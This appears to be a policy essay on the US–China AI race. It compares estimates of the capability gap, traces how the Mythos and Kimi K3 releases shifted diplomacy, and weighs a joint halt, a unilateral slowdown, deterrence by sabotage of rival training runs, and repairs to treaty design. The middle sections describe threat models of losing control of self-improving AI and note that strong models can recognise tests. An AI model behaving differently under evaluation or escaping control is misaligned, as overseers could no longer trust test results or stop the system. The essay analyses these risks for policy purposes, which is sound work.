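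UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models whose weights anyone can download with closed ones, but only on cyber skills. The best downloadable models it tested were Chinese, so it is a rough guide to the US–China gap. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published on 27 November, reports scores from another composite index, by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a percentage.

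| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with older American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI | Downloadable models with closed ones, on cyber | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with the American frontier since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
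| Epoch AI | Downloadable models with closed ones since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 with Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' index | 65 points to 47 |
| China Daily, October 2026 | "Performance" of top models | About 3 percent |

The 3 percent figure is the least informative of these, because strong and weak models score almost alike near the top of an easy test, as they did on the science questions. CAISI's eight-month estimate also has critics. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that Artificial Analysis found a steady gap where CAISI found a widening one. However, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. The tests DeepSeek chose put V4 Pro only about two months behind.

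How Kimi K3 compares with American models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that when it came out in July, it beat the best American models in front-end coding on Arena, an AI evaluation site. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index but had dropped to ninth behind newer American models by mid-September. In the British and American cyber tests, it never achieved the most serious kind of browser attack in 41 tries, while the best American models managed it in 20 on average.

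Recent estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI cluster around six or seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half. Tom's Hardware forecasts that it could reach nine as American companies block distillation and the November chip rule takes effect.

When AI progress speeds up, a lag that stays the same in months becomes a larger gap in capability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, a country with a seven-month lead has models that can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as its rival's. If it doubles every four months, they can handle tasks 3.4 times as long. Beijing could therefore have more to fear each year even if it falls no further behind in months.

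### How Mythos changed Washington's position

During the transition to Trump's second term, Sullivan urged the incoming team to continue the AI dialogue with China. He told the Los Angeles Times that the team took a laissez-faire view and "didn't seem particularly interested". After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, members of the administration began to say that some regulation might be prudent, according to a ChinaFile contributor. On the Sunday before Trump's May trip to Beijing, a senior official told reporters that the two countries should set up a channel to discuss AI. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue that week, and soon afterwards an executive order created a voluntary 30-day government check before companies release their strongest models.

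Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted the talks, but there are other possible reasons. Trump came home from Beijing with few concrete results, and a dialogue is easy to announce. The senior official presented the channel as routine, like those the two countries have on other subjects. Mythos also confirmed the American lead, which Bessent thought put the US in a good position to talk. And Sullivan, who started the earlier talks, has an interest in describing the change as a conversion.

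The executive order is the best evidence that Mythos influenced Washington, because a president who only wanted something to sign in Beijing had no need to ask American companies to submit to checks at home. The model probably explains the timing of Washington's move, while the summit explains why it took the form of a dialogue with China. Congress and the agencies were slower to change. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in the same week that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI.

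Mythos explains less of the shift in Beijing's position. Chinese officials still treated runaway AI as an academic subject at the Geneva talks in 2024, but China's safety framework had covered loss of control since September 2025. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". ChinaFile describes both worry in China about the country's cyber defences and a new urgency to build comparable offensive tools.

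Three months later, another surprise, the release of Kimi K3, had the opposite effect. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, responded by arguing that the United States must not let excessive regulation slow it down, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Xiao (2026) recalls in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies and that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. Americans had seen Mythos as a danger, but they saw Kimi K3 as a sign that China was catching up. A shock therefore seems to help diplomacy when it reveals a shared vulnerability and to harm it when it changes who appears to be ahead. The harm was limited in this case, since Trump and Xi still approved the incident channel in September.

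### The case for a joint halt

Some people think Rudd's framework would fail however well diplomats ran it, because it leaves the development of more capable AI to open competition. They argue that if models came to do most AI research, each generation could produce the next one faster, a process called an intelligence explosion. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models already speed up their own research.

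Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race towards that point: a rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the resulting system. Rudd's framework deals mainly with war. Its incident channel would be of little use if people lost control, because a warning helps only if somebody can still stop the system. Tests before release would also become less reliable, because the strongest models can often recognise a test, according to evidence cited by Rendall and colleagues.

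On this view, the two governments have to limit development itself. The draft treaty on superintelligence, whose verification clauses borrow from the missile agreements, would cap the size of training runs and restrict some kinds of research. Ansari wants Congress to start with a domestic pause. A joint halt would also ease the commitment problem, since neither country would grow stronger through AI or have to rely on the other's later restraint.

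The evidence for an intelligence explosion is still thin. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar on the risk of AI seeking power against its makers' wishes. Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that there is none. A government can act on a risk of that size without being certain of it, but giving up a lead would take a good deal of conviction.

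A halt also offers the largest reward for cheating, because even slow secret progress produces a lead when everyone else has stopped. Inspectors could count large chip clusters, but a small team improving its algorithms on a few machines would be much harder to find. If the payoff for cheating (T) is 9 or above, even a fairly patient government might not comply.

Uncertainty about China's intentions is a further difficulty. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that Americans see one race to match human intelligence, while the Chinese see several, mostly to spread AI through industry. If so, Beijing would give up little in a joint halt and could still ask for something in return. Remler doubts that China is behind by choice. Matt Sheehan described a suspicion in Washington that China's talk of applications hides a secret programme "in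 the mountains somewhere", although most insiders do not believe it.

### Slowing down without a treaty

The United States might be able to slow down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves effort by riding behind the leader. These developers learn from American models through distillation, copy proven methods, and buy similar training material more cheaply. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese companies would learn from it about six months later, so the real gap might hardly change. Cutting American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

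tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, likewise separate what Chinese companies build from their own chips, talent and data from what they take from the United States. Only the first part would keep growing at its own pace. These estimates depend on how much distillation contributes, which Chinese companies dispute. They also concern a moderate slowdown. In a long American halt, Chinese developers would eventually run out of things to copy and have to do the work themselves, and then they could pass the Americans.

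Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In practice, she writes, the answer seems to be "the larger, the better". Sacks, for instance, used a lead of six to nine months as an argument for speed, saying that "every month counts". A policy of getting further ahead first and slowing down later may therefore never lead to a slowdown.

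A slowdown that each country adopts for its own reasons would be easier for Rudd's framework to accommodate than a treaty. It would resemble Sheehan's parallel measures, and Washington would not have to prove that China had stopped. But it depends on Americans feeling safe enough to slow down, and a good Chinese model can take away that sense of safety in a week, as Kimi K3 nearly did.

### Deterrence by sabotage

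Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats rather than a treaty to restrain AI rivals. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals would start with espionage, then covertly spoil training runs, and strike the data centres as a last resort. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. Wang is the Meta executive whose November essay led Ansari to call for a ban.

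The threat of sabotage addresses the commitment problem because a declining state need not believe the rising state's promises if it can stop that state by force. The threat also lowers T, the payoff from cheating, because a state that expects sabotage cannot count on keeping the lead it gains by cheating. Rudd, who thinks no set of rules works without deterrence, could accept these points.

But the rival has to know when a bid for dominance has begun, and research is automated gradually. Satellites cannot show when a laboratory's models start doing most of its work. Rendall and colleagues doubt the threat for other reasons. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a programme. It is also hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that look harmless. They add that the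 United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it could see its rival's AI improving itself.

Sabotage would also damage the arrangements that Rudd wants. His proposed ban on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure would have to either include or exclude data centres. Including them would remove the deterrent, while excluding them would allow each country to break into the other's laboratories, where an intruder could cause the loss of control that everyone wants to avoid.

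### Repairs

Negotiators could make rules last longer by defining thresholds by a model's effects instead of its size, because developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power. A duty to report any AI intrusion that interrupts hospital care, for example, applies equally to the models of 2024 and 2028. But effects appear only after the damage is done, so this approach suits incident reports and red lines between states much better than checks before release.

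Those checks need a measure of capability that testers can update. CAISI's method provides one by putting models and tasks on a common scale. Testers can replace questions that every model now answers with harder ones, as long as they test some models on both the old and new sets. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, makes the related suggestion that American and Chinese engineers agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities before their governments agree on what to do about the results, citing civil aviation as an example.

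Scheduled reviews would catch outdated rules if they were frequent enough. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews and almost threefold between half-yearly ones. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, expert panels must report at least every four years, and members can then tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty. AI negotiators could copy this procedure, but they would need reviews far more often than every four years.

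Each review also gives both countries a chance to reopen the bargain. A country that had grown stronger since the last review could ask for better terms, and either could refuse to meet unless it got its way in a dispute over chips or Taiwan. It would be safer to let reviewers change only a technical annex, not the promises themselves, and to keep the old annex in force if a meeting fails.

A joint technical group like the one Xiao of Tsinghua University proposes could write the annex. The group would meet regularly, online or in third countries, so that researchers need not fear for their visas or careers. Xiao would start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, because both governments lack people who understand the most advanced models. Most of the experts work at companies and universities, which cannot make policy.

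Britain and the United States have shown how fast such a group could work. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, though it was preliminary and its overall cyber score rested on a single benchmark. The two institutes are also allies and trust each other with their tests. A group with Chinese members would be slower and would know less about closed American models. It might still tell both governments within weeks that an agreed threshold had become meaningless, a job nobody had between Geneva and Shenzhen.

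Xiao also asks both sides to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. The November chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit and did not stop it, so the timing may matter less for leaders than she thinks. Technical officials, though, have less freedom to ignore such a dispute.

Agreeing on plans in advance is the most useful way to prepare the framework for a crisis that moves faster than diplomats can. Rudd wanted security advisers to talk through a blockade of Taiwan, and they could also talk through a case in which a laboratory finds its models improving themselves faster than its staff can follow. They would settle who calls whom, what the laboratory shuts down, and what evidence the other government sees in the first two days.

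Both governments would have reason to follow a plan for stopping a runaway system, because neither can use a system it does not control. But if the system still obeys its owners, the plan would require a country to stop just as it pulls ahead, and Fearon's reasoning suggests that the country would find an excuse not to. Its rival would believe a promise to stop only if keeping it no longer depended entirely on the leading country's choice, for example because inspectors' sensors were already running in that country's data centres.
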